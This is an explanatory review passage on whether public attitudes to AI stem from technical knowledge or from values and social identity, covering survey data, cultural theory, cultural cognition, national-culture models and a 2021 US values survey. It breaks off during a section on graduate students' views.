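# Cultural values and social identity as drivers of public perceptions of artificial intelligence

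## Do attitudes to AI come from knowledge or from values?

Public perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI) are the public's beliefs and judgements about it, including whether it will do good or harm, which tasks it should take on and who should control it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of these perceptions and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and about 12 per cent on experiments built into surveys. Much of this research tries to explain why people disagree about AI. One explanation is that some people know more about the technology than others. A competing explanation is that people hold different values and belong to different groups.

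Young Americans have more experience of AI than older Americans but are more pessimistic about it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge makes people view AI more favourably. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026 for *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). Among adults under 30, 66 per cent had heard a lot about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 66 per cent used them, compared with 20 and 23 per cent of people aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 48 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 35 per cent of the older group. Part of that gap arises because more of the older group were unsure (21 per cent, against 8 per cent of the younger). Excluding those respondents, the shares are roughly 52 and 44 per cent, so the younger group is still more pessimistic.

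Concern about AI did not fall as Americans got used to chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that chatbot use among US adults rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 22–28 June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. AI also changed a great deal in those years, so people may have been reacting to a different technology.

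Other comparisons favour the knowledge explanation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on interviews held in 25 countries between January and June 2025. People with less education had generally heard less about AI and were more worried about it, and older adults were more worried than younger ones in 18 of the countries. But awareness also rose with national income, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports from a newer 37-country survey that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. So familiarity goes with less worry in some comparisons and more in others. People who have heard a lot about chatbots also may not know how they work, so none of these figures can settle the question.

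### The deficit model and its rival

According to the knowledge explanation, which researchers call the *deficit model*, people distrust a technology because they do not understand it, so explaining it should win them over. If this is right, better-informed people should be more favourable, and groups that disagree should differ less when one compares only members with the same level of knowledge.

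The idea that attitudes depend on knowledge, known as the deficit model, is older than the debate about AI. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) traced it through research on the public understanding of science (PUS). Experts had considered the idea common sense, but Bauer, Allum and Miller thought its critics had a valid point. The critics did not show that knowledge is irrelevant, though. In *Science in society*, Sturgis and Allum (2004) tested the deficit model and its rival on the same survey data and found that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, but that the relationship is more complex than the deficit model allows.

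The rival view is that people judge a technology by their values and their group's position on it. Someone who values equality will want to know who gains and who loses from AI, and facts about how a neural network works don't answer that question. Group loyalty can shape attitudes with even less information, since a person may adopt the position of a party or a church.

One recent shift in American opinion seems to reflect group loyalty. Gottfried and colleagues found that in 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. Changes in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain this reversal. But because the question was about the government, many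 people were probably rating the administration rather than AI. Distrust of AI companies is slightly clearer evidence. It was about equal in the two parties in 2024 (60 and 59 per cent), but 12 points higher among Democrats in 2026.

Biały and colleagues favor the values explanation, writing that support for AI is "not merely a function of knowledge or technological literacy". However, they make this claim while defining their terms and do not base it on a statistical comparison of knowledge and values.

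Attitudes to AI may also come from self-interest, which a comparison of knowledge and values can overlook. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, connects young adults' rising concern with the fear that AI will take jobs. A 22-year-old looking for a first job may understand AI well and hold the same values as a retired neighbour, but still have more to lose from it.

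### Four judgements that surveys call an attitude

An attitude to AI is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of it, but surveys measure judgements of different things. Koenig (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, distinguishes between people's acceptance of AI for their own use, of handing tasks to it, and of its adoption by society. Views on regulation are a fourth kind of attitude. Responses to these questions differ a lot, even within one country and one year.

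- **Effect on society.** In February 2026, 40 per cent of US adults expected AI's effect on society to be negative and 16 per cent expected it to be positive, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Asked about the effect on themselves, people were less gloomy (31 and 23 per cent).
- **Own use.** In the same survey 49 per cent used chatbots.
- **Handing over decisions.** Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026. Some 78 per cent were open to AI translating for patients, including 26 per cent who would let it do so with no human check. Only 5 per cent would let AI decide insurance claims on its own, and 46 per cent wanted it to have no part in those decisions.
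- **Regulation.** Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a poll of 24–28 September 2026 in which 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, among them 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and on that the parties hardly differed.

Some of the people who use chatbots do not expect a positive effect on society. If 49 per cent of adults use chatbots and only 16 per cent expect a positive effect, then at least 33 per cent use them without expecting one. Among adults under 30, 66 per cent use chatbots and 48 per cent expect harm. Those shares add up to 114 per cent, so at least 14 per cent of this age group must do both.

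A hospital receptionist might draft letters with a chatbot every day and still expect AI to make society worse. She would gladly have it translate for patients but never let it decide their insurance claims, and she would want strict government regulation but not trust the government to provide it. These views are consistent, but she would look like a supporter of AI in a survey about using it and an opponent in a survey about its effects on society. Some scales mix both kinds of question. The General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway introduced in 2020, has items on a person's interest in using AI and items on what it offers the country's economy.

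Knowledge and values could also matter to different degrees for different judgements. Knowing how often a translation program makes mistakes directly helps people decide whether to rely on it, but helps them much less in judging whether AI will concentrate wealth.

### Values, worldviews, dimensions, identities and knowledge

The explanations need separate terms, and studies of AI opinion do not always distinguish between them. The questions below illustrate each type, though exact wordings vary between surveys.

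| Term | Meaning | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A broad and lasting standard of what matters, which a person applies to many subjects | "How important is it that children learn obedience?" |
| Cultural worldview | A preference for a way of organising society, usually individualist versus communitarian and hierarchical versus egalitarian | "Do you agree that the government interferes too much in people's lives?" |
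| Cultural dimension | A score that ranks whole countries on a trait such as individualism or uncertainty avoidance (unease about unclear situations) | "How often do you feel nervous at work?", with the answers averaged for each country |
| Social identity | The part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group | "How important is being a Democrat to how you see yourself?" |
| Technical knowledge | What a person can be shown to know about how AI works | "True or false: a chatbot looks up each of its answers in a store of ready-made replies" |

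Values and worldviews overlap, because a worldview is roughly a set of values about how people should live together, but the two come from different theories and are measured with different questionnaires. Cultural dimensions describe countries, not individuals, so how individualist a particular Swede is cannot be inferred from Sweden's individualism score. Social identity differs from all of these because it need not involve any particular values, so two people can hold the same values and identify with opposing parties.

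In practice, technical knowledge causes the most measurement problems. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists three ways in which researchers measure AI literacy: knowledge tests, self-reports, and project work. Only tests and project work can show what somebody knows. Self-reports measure familiarity or confidence, and a confident person can be wrong. A finding that "knowledge" has little to do with attitudes may therefore depend on which measure the researchers used.

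Science optimism, the belief that science and technology make the world better on the whole, also comes up often in this literature. It is hard to interpret because it falls somewhere between a value and an attitude.

### Correlation, explained variance and cause

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on an AI quiz, and rate AI's effect on society at 4, 2, 8 and 6 out of 10. Higher scorers tend to give higher ratings, with exceptions, so the correlation is 0.6.

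Explained variance is the share of the differences between answers that a statistical model accounts for. Without the quiz, the best guess for each of the four people is the average rating, 5. Those guesses miss by 1, 3, 3 and 1, and the squares of the misses add up to 20. A straight line through the quiz scores gives better guesses (3.2, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.8), which reduce that total to 12.8. The reduction is 7.2 out of 20, or 36 per cent. With a single predictor, explained variance is always the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.2, which is common in opinion research, explains only 4 per cent.

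Differences between groups in attitudes to AI can look larger than they are. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers to the World Values Survey from 40,960 people in 24 countries, where fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. People were sorted into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI, and the groups were then compared on whether they thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Among those who chose "good" or "bad", the share choosing "good" ranged from 49.1 per cent in the least favourable group to 62.2 per cent in the most favourable. Even if respondents were split evenly between those two groups, group membership would explain less than 2 per cent of the variance in answers, because every group contains many people on both sides. A 13-point gap may still matter to a government, but it is little help in predicting one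 person's view.

A factor can help predict people's attitudes to AI without causing them, usually because a third factor is linked to both. In a hypothetical group, 80 of 100 graduates and 20 of 100 non-graduates pass a quiz about AI. Whether or not they passed, 60 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of non-graduates favour AI. Of the 100 people who passed, 54 therefore favour AI (48 graduates and 6 non-graduates), compared with 36 of the 100 who failed (12 graduates and 24 non-graduates). This 18-point gap is due entirely to something about graduates other than their knowledge of AI, perhaps their incomes or the jobs they do.

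The same problem affects values, and causation can also run from AI to values. Someone who has lost work to AI may start to say that technology makes the world worse, or become strongly committed to equality. A survey that asks about values and AI at the same time cannot show which came first. Flanders and Nungsari found that science optimism was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI across the countries they studied, but they present this as a descriptive finding, not a causal one. The two measures also overlap, because someone who thinks technology improves the world has already partly answered the question about AI.

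### What "not technical knowledge alone" would have to mean

The claim that attitudes to AI do not come from technical knowledge alone is almost certainly true if taken literally, because no knowledge quiz can fully explain people's opinions on any subject. The claim would have to be stronger to be worth testing.

A modest version of the claim that attitudes to AI come from values is that values help predict attitudes even among people who know equally much about AI. Suppose knowledge alone explains 5 per cent of the variance in attitudes, values alone explain 10 per cent, and both together explain 12 per cent. Values then add 7 points to what knowledge explains, knowledge adds 2 points to what values explain, and the remaining 3 points are shared. Researchers can't attribute those 3 points to either without knowing whether values lead people to learn about AI or learning about AI changes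 their values.

A fair comparison of how well values and knowledge predict attitudes to AI requires measuring both with similar care. If researchers measure values with forty questions and knowledge with three, the comparison favours values. A crude quiz also misses much of what people know, and researchers will wrongly attribute the effect of that missing knowledge to any value that correlates with it.

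A stronger version of the claim is that the effect of knowledge differs with people's values. For example, learning more about AI might make egalitarians warier and individualists keener. An average over both groups could then show no effect of knowledge, even though it affected everyone. The strongest version is the causal claim that attitudes would change if values or group cues changed while knowledge stayed the same. Only experiments, or surveys that return to the same people, can come close to testing this claim.

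Each version must also specify the judgement it covers, since evidence on willingness to use a chatbot is not evidence on regulation. Each must be falsifiable too. The modest version is wrong if values no longer help predict attitudes once researchers measure knowledge well. The bolder version is wrong if the same lesson moves people of every worldview in the same direction by about the same amount. The causal version is wrong if changing values or group cues, with knowledge held constant, does not change attitudes.

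## Theories linking values, culture and identity to views of technology

The main theories in this field all came from work on subjects other than AI. Some grew out of arguments about nuclear power and pollution, others out of surveys comparing nations, and one out of experiments on schoolboys. Their predictions about AI are mostly extensions of that earlier work, and some of the theories extend to AI more naturally than others.

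### Cultural theory: danger and blame

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Tansey and O'Riordan's *Cultural theory and risk* (1999) retells one of their examples, a belief among the Hima people of Uganda that contact with women makes cattle sicken and die. Cattle did die, but this explanation also kept men and women in separate roles. In fourteenth-century Europe, dirty water was a constant hazard, but it became a political issue only when people accused Jews of poisoning the wells.

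Douglas and Wildavsky thought that modern people select dangers in much the same way as premodern people did. In their view, every way of organising social life needs its members to follow its rules, and a danger gives them grounds to blame those who don't. People therefore take seriously the dangers that discredit opponents of their way of life and play down those that would discredit their own side. This makes an argument about whether a technology is safe partly an argument about how to run society.

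The theory places ways of life on two axes. *Group* is how much of a person's life takes place inside a close-knit group. *Grid* is how far rules and ranks fix what that person may do. A soldier in a regiment is high on both, and a market trader is low on both. The axes give four worldviews, each with its own fears:

- Individualists (low group, low grid) like competition and think that nature recovers from most shocks. They should see AI as an opportunity and regulation as the danger.
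- Hierarchists (high group, high grid) trust experts and officials to keep risks within limits, and fear disorder. They should accept AI that the authorities approve of, and worry about uses such as fraud.
- Egalitarians (high group, low grid) think that nature is fragile and that big business and government cause injustice. They should fear that AI will concentrate power.
- Fatalists (low group, high grid) live under rules they had no part in making and regard events as a lottery. They should see little point in either supporting or opposing AI.

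*A multilevel model of risk and benefit perception* (Shih, Scheufele and Corley, 2009) describes similar expectations about new technology in general but leaves out fatalists. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan fills the fatalists' position on the axes with a cowboy who resents outside interference with his ranch but rules over his family and ranch hands. Such a man would dismiss environmental risks but worry about social deviance. If a resigned fatalist and a self-assured rancher can occupy the same position, the axes alone don't determine what people fear.

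Another objection is that worldview questionnaires resemble political ones. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, built the first scales from existing surveys of San Francisco and Oakland. One of his individualism items was "I support less government regulation of business". People who agree with it and also oppose regulating AI are giving nearly the same answer twice. His egalitarianism scale included a complaint about technological growth, so it already partly measured attitudes to technology.

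In a small American study, worldviews explained little of the variation in how people perceived social problems and risks, and little that political attitudes did not also explain. Sjöberg gave Dake's worldview scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California (*World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, 1998). The scales explained on average 9.3 per cent of the variance in concern about 36 social problems and 3.4 per cent of the variance in ratings of 51 risks. Political attitudes explained almost as much (7.1 and 2.7 per cent), largely for the same problems. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory is probably just wrong.

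That conclusion seems too strong. Sjöberg explained far more of the variance by adding each person's average rating of all the other risks, but that average mostly reflects a general tendency to worry or to give high ratings. It can't explain why one person fears AI and another fears crime, which is the kind of difference cultural theory is meant to explain. The theory's most distinctive prediction is therefore that egalitarians and hierarchists who know the same amount about AI should worry about different things, even if they are equally worried overall.

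### Cultural cognition: evidence that suits the group

Douglas and Wildavsky explained beliefs about danger by their usefulness to a way of life, but this does not explain how individuals come to hold them. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition offers an explanation based on individual psychology. People depend on their groups for friendship, status and practical help, and they risk losing these if they hold an opinion that the group rejects. Being wrong about a large public risk does them almost no harm, because one person's opinion hardly affects policy. So they unconsciously favour the group's view, look for evidence that supports it and find fault with evidence against it.

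*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City, whose colleagues might shun him if he worried about climate change. Values also affect whom people regard as an expert. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) found that values shape people's beliefs about whether scientists agree. Two groups that both want to follow the science can therefore take opposite positions.

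Better reasoning could make disagreement worse, because skilled reasoners can find more reasons to keep their group's view. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2012 on 1,540 US adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and answered science and maths questions. People whose worldviews put them in both the more egalitarian and the more communitarian half of the sample rated the risk 7.4 on average, compared with 3.15 for those in both the more hierarchical and the more individualist half. This gap was wider than political orientation alone would predict between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, so party loyalty does not fully explain it.

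The gap was also wider among people with higher science and maths scores. Higher scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), though even the larger correlation explains only about 1.4 per cent of the variance. A single survey can't show that learning widened the gap, because people who follow public affairs may both do better on science quizzes and know better what their own side thinks.

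The best-known experimental evidence for this effect has not held up well. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, people read a table of results about either gun control or a skin cream. Those who were good with numbers usually read the table more accurately, but they lost this advantage when the correct answer went against their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People who were good with numbers did better whether or not the answer suited their politics, but participants overall were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when it did. There is therefore decent evidence that people favour results that suit their politics, but much weaker evidence that numerical skill increases this bias.

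Cultural cognition could also explain some gaps between demographic groups. White men in the US tend to rate risks lower than women and minorities do. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, Kahan and his collaborators traced this gap for environmental risks to white men with hierarchical worldviews, who had the most status to lose if industry was blamed for environmental harm. The gaps by race and sex disappeared once the researchers controlled for worldviews and for the stronger effect of hierarchy among men. Perceptions of AI might follow the same pattern, but AI could also threaten the standing of managers and engineers, so it is less clear whether hierarchical white men would rate its risks as low.

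*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) used surveys from April and May 2021 to study how individualism and egalitarianism relate to attitudes to AI, and added risk aversion and scepticism about technology. Its statistical model assumes that values can affect attitudes to AI but not the reverse. The researchers reasoned that AI was too small a part of public debate to change people's basic values. This assumption was reasonable in 2021, but is harder to defend now that about half of US adults use chatbots.

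The theory predicts that people with opposing worldviews will disagree more about AI after reading the same balanced information, as happened in an experiment on nanotechnology. A bolder prediction is that the gap will be widest among people who know the most about AI. In established disputes, both predictions depend on groups having taken sides. Americans may have taken sides on the pace of AI development, where the poll Labow reported found a clear party gap, but not on human control of AI, where it found almost none.

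### National culture: Hofstede, Schwartz, and Inglehart and Welzel

While cultural theory mainly concerns disagreements within a society, theories of national culture concern differences between societies. People who grow up with the same schools, laws and workplaces learn similar expectations about authority, rules and groups, and they bring these expectations to new technologies.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede analyzed surveys that IBM gave its employees between 1967 and 1973. The surveys covered more than 100,000 people, according to *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*. He compared countries' average answers and identified four cultural dimensions: power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, masculinity (putting achievement before care for others) and uncertainty avoidance. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence.

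The uncertainty avoidance score, for example, is based on employees' answers to three questions about work, not technology. Employees rated how strongly they agreed that nobody should break company rules and how often they felt nervous at work, both on scales from 1 (strong agreement, or always nervous) to 5, and said how long they planned to stay with the company. A country's score is 300, minus 30 times the average answer about rules, minus 40 times the average answer about nervousness, minus the percentage planning to leave within five years. If both averages are 3 and 25 per cent plan to leave, the score is 300 − 90 − 120 − 25 = 65. If employees are more nervous and the nervousness average falls to 2.5, the score rises to 85.

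Countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance should be warier of AI, because its mistakes are hard to foresee. *Whose Values Are AI Models Aligning With?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes Japan and Germany as high in uncertainty avoidance and China and the Nordic countries as low, so people in Japan and Germany should be more worried. But one could also argue the opposite, since people who dislike ambiguity may welcome a machine that applies rules consistently.

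Hofstede's original scores are also based on survey answers that are more than 50 years old and come from one company's staff. He first scored 40 countries, and the list later grew to 74 countries and regions, partly through studies of other populations, as SALTO-YOUTH's *Geert Hofstede work on cultural differences* explains. Each country gets a single score, which treats a farmer and a software engineer as having the same culture. When researchers surveyed nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries to check the model, the results did not support two of its dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity.

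The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started with a theory of values rather than patterns in a company's data. His *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise, including security, power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In his original survey, people rate how important several dozen items are as guiding principles in their lives. Researchers correct for some people's tendency to rate everything highly, then average the answers within each country. The country scores describe three contrasts: embeddedness in a group versus autonomy, hierarchy versus egalitarianism, and mastery of the world versus harmony with it.

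Schwartz keeps individuals' scores separate from countries' scores because the same answers can form different patterns at the two levels, which he compares directly in *Values*. Individuals who value power tend to care less about humility, but countries that value power tend to value humility too, perhaps because a society with many ranks needs people who accept low ones. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) also published both kinds of scores for managers and professionals in 50 societies.

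From the country scores, one would expect mastery cultures to be keener on AI than harmony cultures. Predictions from individual values are less clear. A person who values security might fear AI, but Liu and colleagues link valuing security with welcoming robots that disinfected hotels and airports during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes. They averaged each country's answers to ten questions or short sets of questions, then used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, obedience, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and covers economic priorities, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust in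 other people.

Inglehart and Welzel explain movement along the axes by economic development. Industrialisation weakens religious authority, and people who grow up with material security then care more about autonomy and having a say. Shih and colleagues cite findings that countries with larger service sectors have stronger self-expression values, which are associated with greater trust. But this association is partly built into the measure, because the self-expression axis includes a question about trust.

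The theory suggests that people who grew up with scarcity will welcome the growth expected from AI, while people who take security for granted will worry more about losing control. That would fit Lippert's report that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. But income might produce this pattern even if values play no role. Schwartz (2006), in *A theory of cultural value orientations*, argues that culture mediates the effects of social structure, which would mean that wealth changes values, which then change attitudes. To support this for AI, researchers would need to show that equally rich countries with different values also differ in their attitudes.

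### Social identity: AI as a rival

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The boys then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups. They could not give any to themselves, but they favoured their own group, and often gave it less than they could have in order to put it further ahead of the other.

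Tajfel and John Turner built social identity theory partly on these results. People sort themselves and others into groups, and some of their self-esteem comes from their own group's standing. They judge that standing by comparing their group with others, so an unfavourable comparison threatens their self-esteem. Members of a low-status group may leave if they can do so easily. Otherwise, they may fight for higher status if they think the ranking is unfair and can change, or look for another comparison that favours them.

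A translator whose work a chatbot can now do might therefore change careers, campaign for rules that require human translators, or insist that real translation takes a feeling for culture that machines lack. The theory predicts that translators who identify strongly with their profession will judge AI more harshly than those who identify with it weakly but face the same risk of losing work. A test of this must compare translators at equal risk, because otherwise self-interest could explain the difference.

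People might also see AI as a rival to humanity. If AI matches humans at reasoning, they may attach more importance to emotion or moral judgement and oppose giving AI tasks that require either. But since everyone is human, this can explain disagreement about AI only if being human matters more to some people's self-image than to others'. The explanation also assumes that people see AI as an outsider, but a programmer might see it as an achievement of their own profession.

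Social identity theory explains reactions to AI as responses to a threat to the group, whereas cultural cognition requires only that the group has a position on AI. The weakness of social identity theory is that almost any reaction fits it, since leaving the group, fighting for its status and changing how members compare it with other groups all count as responses to threat. Researchers can test the theory properly only if they first predict the reaction from how easily people can leave the group and how fair they think its status is.

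### Multiple modernities: one value on both sides

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that modernising societies adopt similar technologies and institutions but interpret them through their own traditions and political conflicts, so they do not become alike. Inglehart and Welzel also accept that religious and historical traditions have lasting effects, but they expect economic development to push values in broadly the same direction.

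If AI means different things in different societies, the same value can lead people to support it in one and oppose it in another. Egalitarians might welcome a cheap AI tutor in a country where rich families buy private tuition, but oppose AI where it is best known for replacing workers. People who respect authority could support AI where the government promotes it as a national project and oppose it where religious leaders condemn it. Kahan makes a similar point about guns, asking why hierarchists in England and the US should be expected to share a view of them when the two countries have such different histories.

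A theory that fits both support for AI and opposition to it predicts very little. To make it testable, researchers would have to measure what AI means to people in each country before looking at how values relate to attitudes. For instance, they could ask people who controls AI and who profits from it, and predict that egalitarians will favour it only where people think the benefits are widely shared. They would also have to rule out the possibility that people understand the survey questions differently in different languages.

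### Predictions and possible refutations

The predictions below compare people or countries with similar technical knowledge, unless knowledge is part of the prediction. If their knowledge differed, the deficit model could explain the same results.

| Theory | Prediction about AI | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory | Egalitarians fear concentrated power, hierarchists fear disorder and individualists fear regulation | Worldviews do not predict which dangers people pick out, or do so only because they overlap with political ideology |
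| Cultural cognition | Balanced information drives people with opposing worldviews apart; in the bolder version, the gap is widest among the best informed | The same information brings them together; for the bolder version, the gap is no wider among the best informed |
| Hofstede's dimensions | Countries high in uncertainty avoidance are warier of AI | No such relation appears among equally rich countries, or it disappears with up-to-date scores |
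| Schwartz's cultural values | Mastery cultures favour AI more than harmony cultures | Attitudes do not differ between mastery and harmony cultures of similar wealth |
| Inglehart and Welzel's value change | Worry about losing control to AI rises with self-expression values | Self-expression values add nothing to what national income predicts |
| Social identity theory | Strong identification with a threatened profession goes with harsher views of AI | Identification makes no difference among people who face the same risk to their jobs |
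| Multiple modernities | A value favours AI in some societies and opposes it in others, depending on what AI means there | The value works in the same direction everywhere, or its direction is unrelated to meanings that researchers measured beforehand |

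## National surveys that measure people's values

Opinion polls on AI usually record people's age, education and party, but researchers can't test theories about values without measuring the values too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured them in 2021, when earlier research had rarely looked beyond demographic groups. They surveyed 3,524 US adults from 3 to 30 May and, from 28 April to 8 May, 425 graduate students who had just taken an AI course. The adults came from an online panel and resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and region, though people who answer surveys online may be unusually comfortable with technology.

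### Four values and six uses of AI

The researchers measured individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and techno-scepticism with four statements each. They adapted the first two scales from Kahan's work. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society, while egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or political power. Risk aversion is a dislike of risks in life generally, and techno-scepticism is a general distrust of new technology. Two of the techno-scepticism statements were "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". The other two expressed worry about where technology is leading and the belief that it serves profit more than people.

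People answered these questions about values before they saw any mention of AI, so that their opinions of AI would not influence their answers. They then read a short definition of AI and judged whether it would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, whether people should use it, whether people should manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

The survey then asked the same five questions about AI in predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised news and recommendations, and autonomous weapons. Before answering about each use, people read one argument for it and one against. For example, they read that self-driving cars could prevent accidents caused by human error but might malfunction or be hacked. To avoid tiring people, the researchers asked each member of the public about only three of the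 six uses, but they asked the students about all six.

Cultural theory predicts that people with different worldviews will pick out different dangers, and the six uses of AI allow a rough test of this. Mostly they did not, since a value that went with support for one use usually went with support for the others. The clearest exceptions were policing and weapons, where older and more conservative people were more favourable than others, although they were less favourable to AI in general. But the adults gave such similar answers about all six uses that there was little difference for worldviews to explain.

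### How much the values explained

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the adults' answers with a structural equation model, a set of prediction equations solved together. The model estimates each person's position on a value from what the four answers have in common, so any one badly worded statement has less effect. It also estimates how strongly each factor predicts each judgement. Researchers decide in advance which links, or *paths*, to include. This model included paths from values and demographic characteristics to all five judgements, and from the two judgements about benefit to the three about use, management and regulation.

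To find out how much values contributed, the researchers refitted the model without the paths from values, leaving age, income, political orientation and the other demographic characteristics as predictors.

| Judgement | Variance explained by the full model | Variance explained without paths from values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| People should use AI | 47% | 46% |
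| AI needs careful management | 24% | 9% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

For four of the five judgements, including values at least doubled the explained variance. These contributions are much larger than those Sjöberg found for worldviews and risk ratings. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed all four values at once, so the table does not separate the contribution of techno-scepticism from that of the three broader values.

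Support for use hardly changed because the model could still predict it from perceived benefit. Suppose a one-point rise in individualism raises perceived benefit by 0.3 points, and each point of perceived benefit raises support for use by 0.6 points. Individualism then raises support by 0.18 points through perceived benefit alone. If researchers delete the path from individualism to benefit, people's answers about benefit will still predict their support just as well. A drop of one percentage point therefore doesn't mean that values are irrelevant to support for use. In the full model, about half of the combined effect of values and demographic characteristics on support passed through perceived benefit.

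The 47 per cent figure is also less reliable than the others. When the researchers restored the paths from values and removed those from perceived benefit, explained variance for support for use rose to 77 per cent. In an ordinary regression, removing a predictor can never raise explained variance. It probably rose here because people who saw benefits in AI also supported its use, and the model could now account for this only through larger estimated effects of values and demographic characteristics. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about explained variance for this judgement.

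It is also unclear whether people decide that AI is beneficial before they support it, as the model assumes. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. These opponents may see no benefit in AI because they already object to it. A structural equation model can't determine which comes first, since models with different paths can fit the same answers equally well.

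The survey's model included education and type of job but no test of what people knew about AI, which is a more basic limitation for the dispute between knowledge and values. Some of the effect attributed to values may reflect differences in knowledge. The results show that values help predict attitudes among people with similar incomes, ages and politics, but not necessarily among people with similar knowledge of AI.

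### Why did egalitarians and cautious people favour AI?

Individualists were more favourable to AI, as they are to technology in general. Egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more favourable, which was surprising because research on other technologies usually links both values to scepticism.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. An egalitarian might trust a computer program to judge job applicants more fairly than a prejudiced manager. The researchers note that this hope conflicts with growing evidence of bias in automated decisions. If they are right, egalitarians who know more about AI should be less hopeful, and the students' answers partly fit this prediction. Egalitarianism was associated with more support for automating work among the public than among the students. For autonomous weapons, it was associated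 with more support among the public but less among the students. The researchers think the public may have responded to the argument that such weapons would put fewer soldiers in danger.

The way the survey measured values may also have contributed. In two small pilot surveys, a set that included reversed statements gave unreliable results, so the researchers kept only statements where agreement meant more individualism or more egalitarianism. A person who tends to agree with survey statements in general would then score high on both values, and might also agree that AI is beneficial. There was some sign of this, as the two values were much less opposed among the public than among the students, and most of that difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had failed attention checks. But the survey's other results barely changed, so careless answers are unlikely to be the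 main explanation.

The result for risk aversion may depend on whether the model includes techno-scepticism. Suppose that support for AI correlates at −0.1 with risk aversion and −0.4 with techno-scepticism, and that the two values correlate at 0.5. Taken alone, risk aversion goes with slightly less support, but a regression that includes both values gives it a coefficient of (−0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.5²), or about +0.13. Among people who distrust technology equally, the more cautious ones would favour AI slightly more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concluded instead that the two scales measure largely separate things. The simple correlation between risk aversion and support would help show which interpretation is right.

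### The students: training or values?

The students were far more favourable to AI than the public. On five-point scales, they scored 1.17 points higher on support for using it, 1.04 on personal benefit and 0.82 on benefit to society. Nearly all had a first degree in a technical subject and had worked in computing or another technical field, although only 12 per cent worked directly on AI. Under the deficit model, the obvious explanation for their enthusiasm is that they understood the technology.

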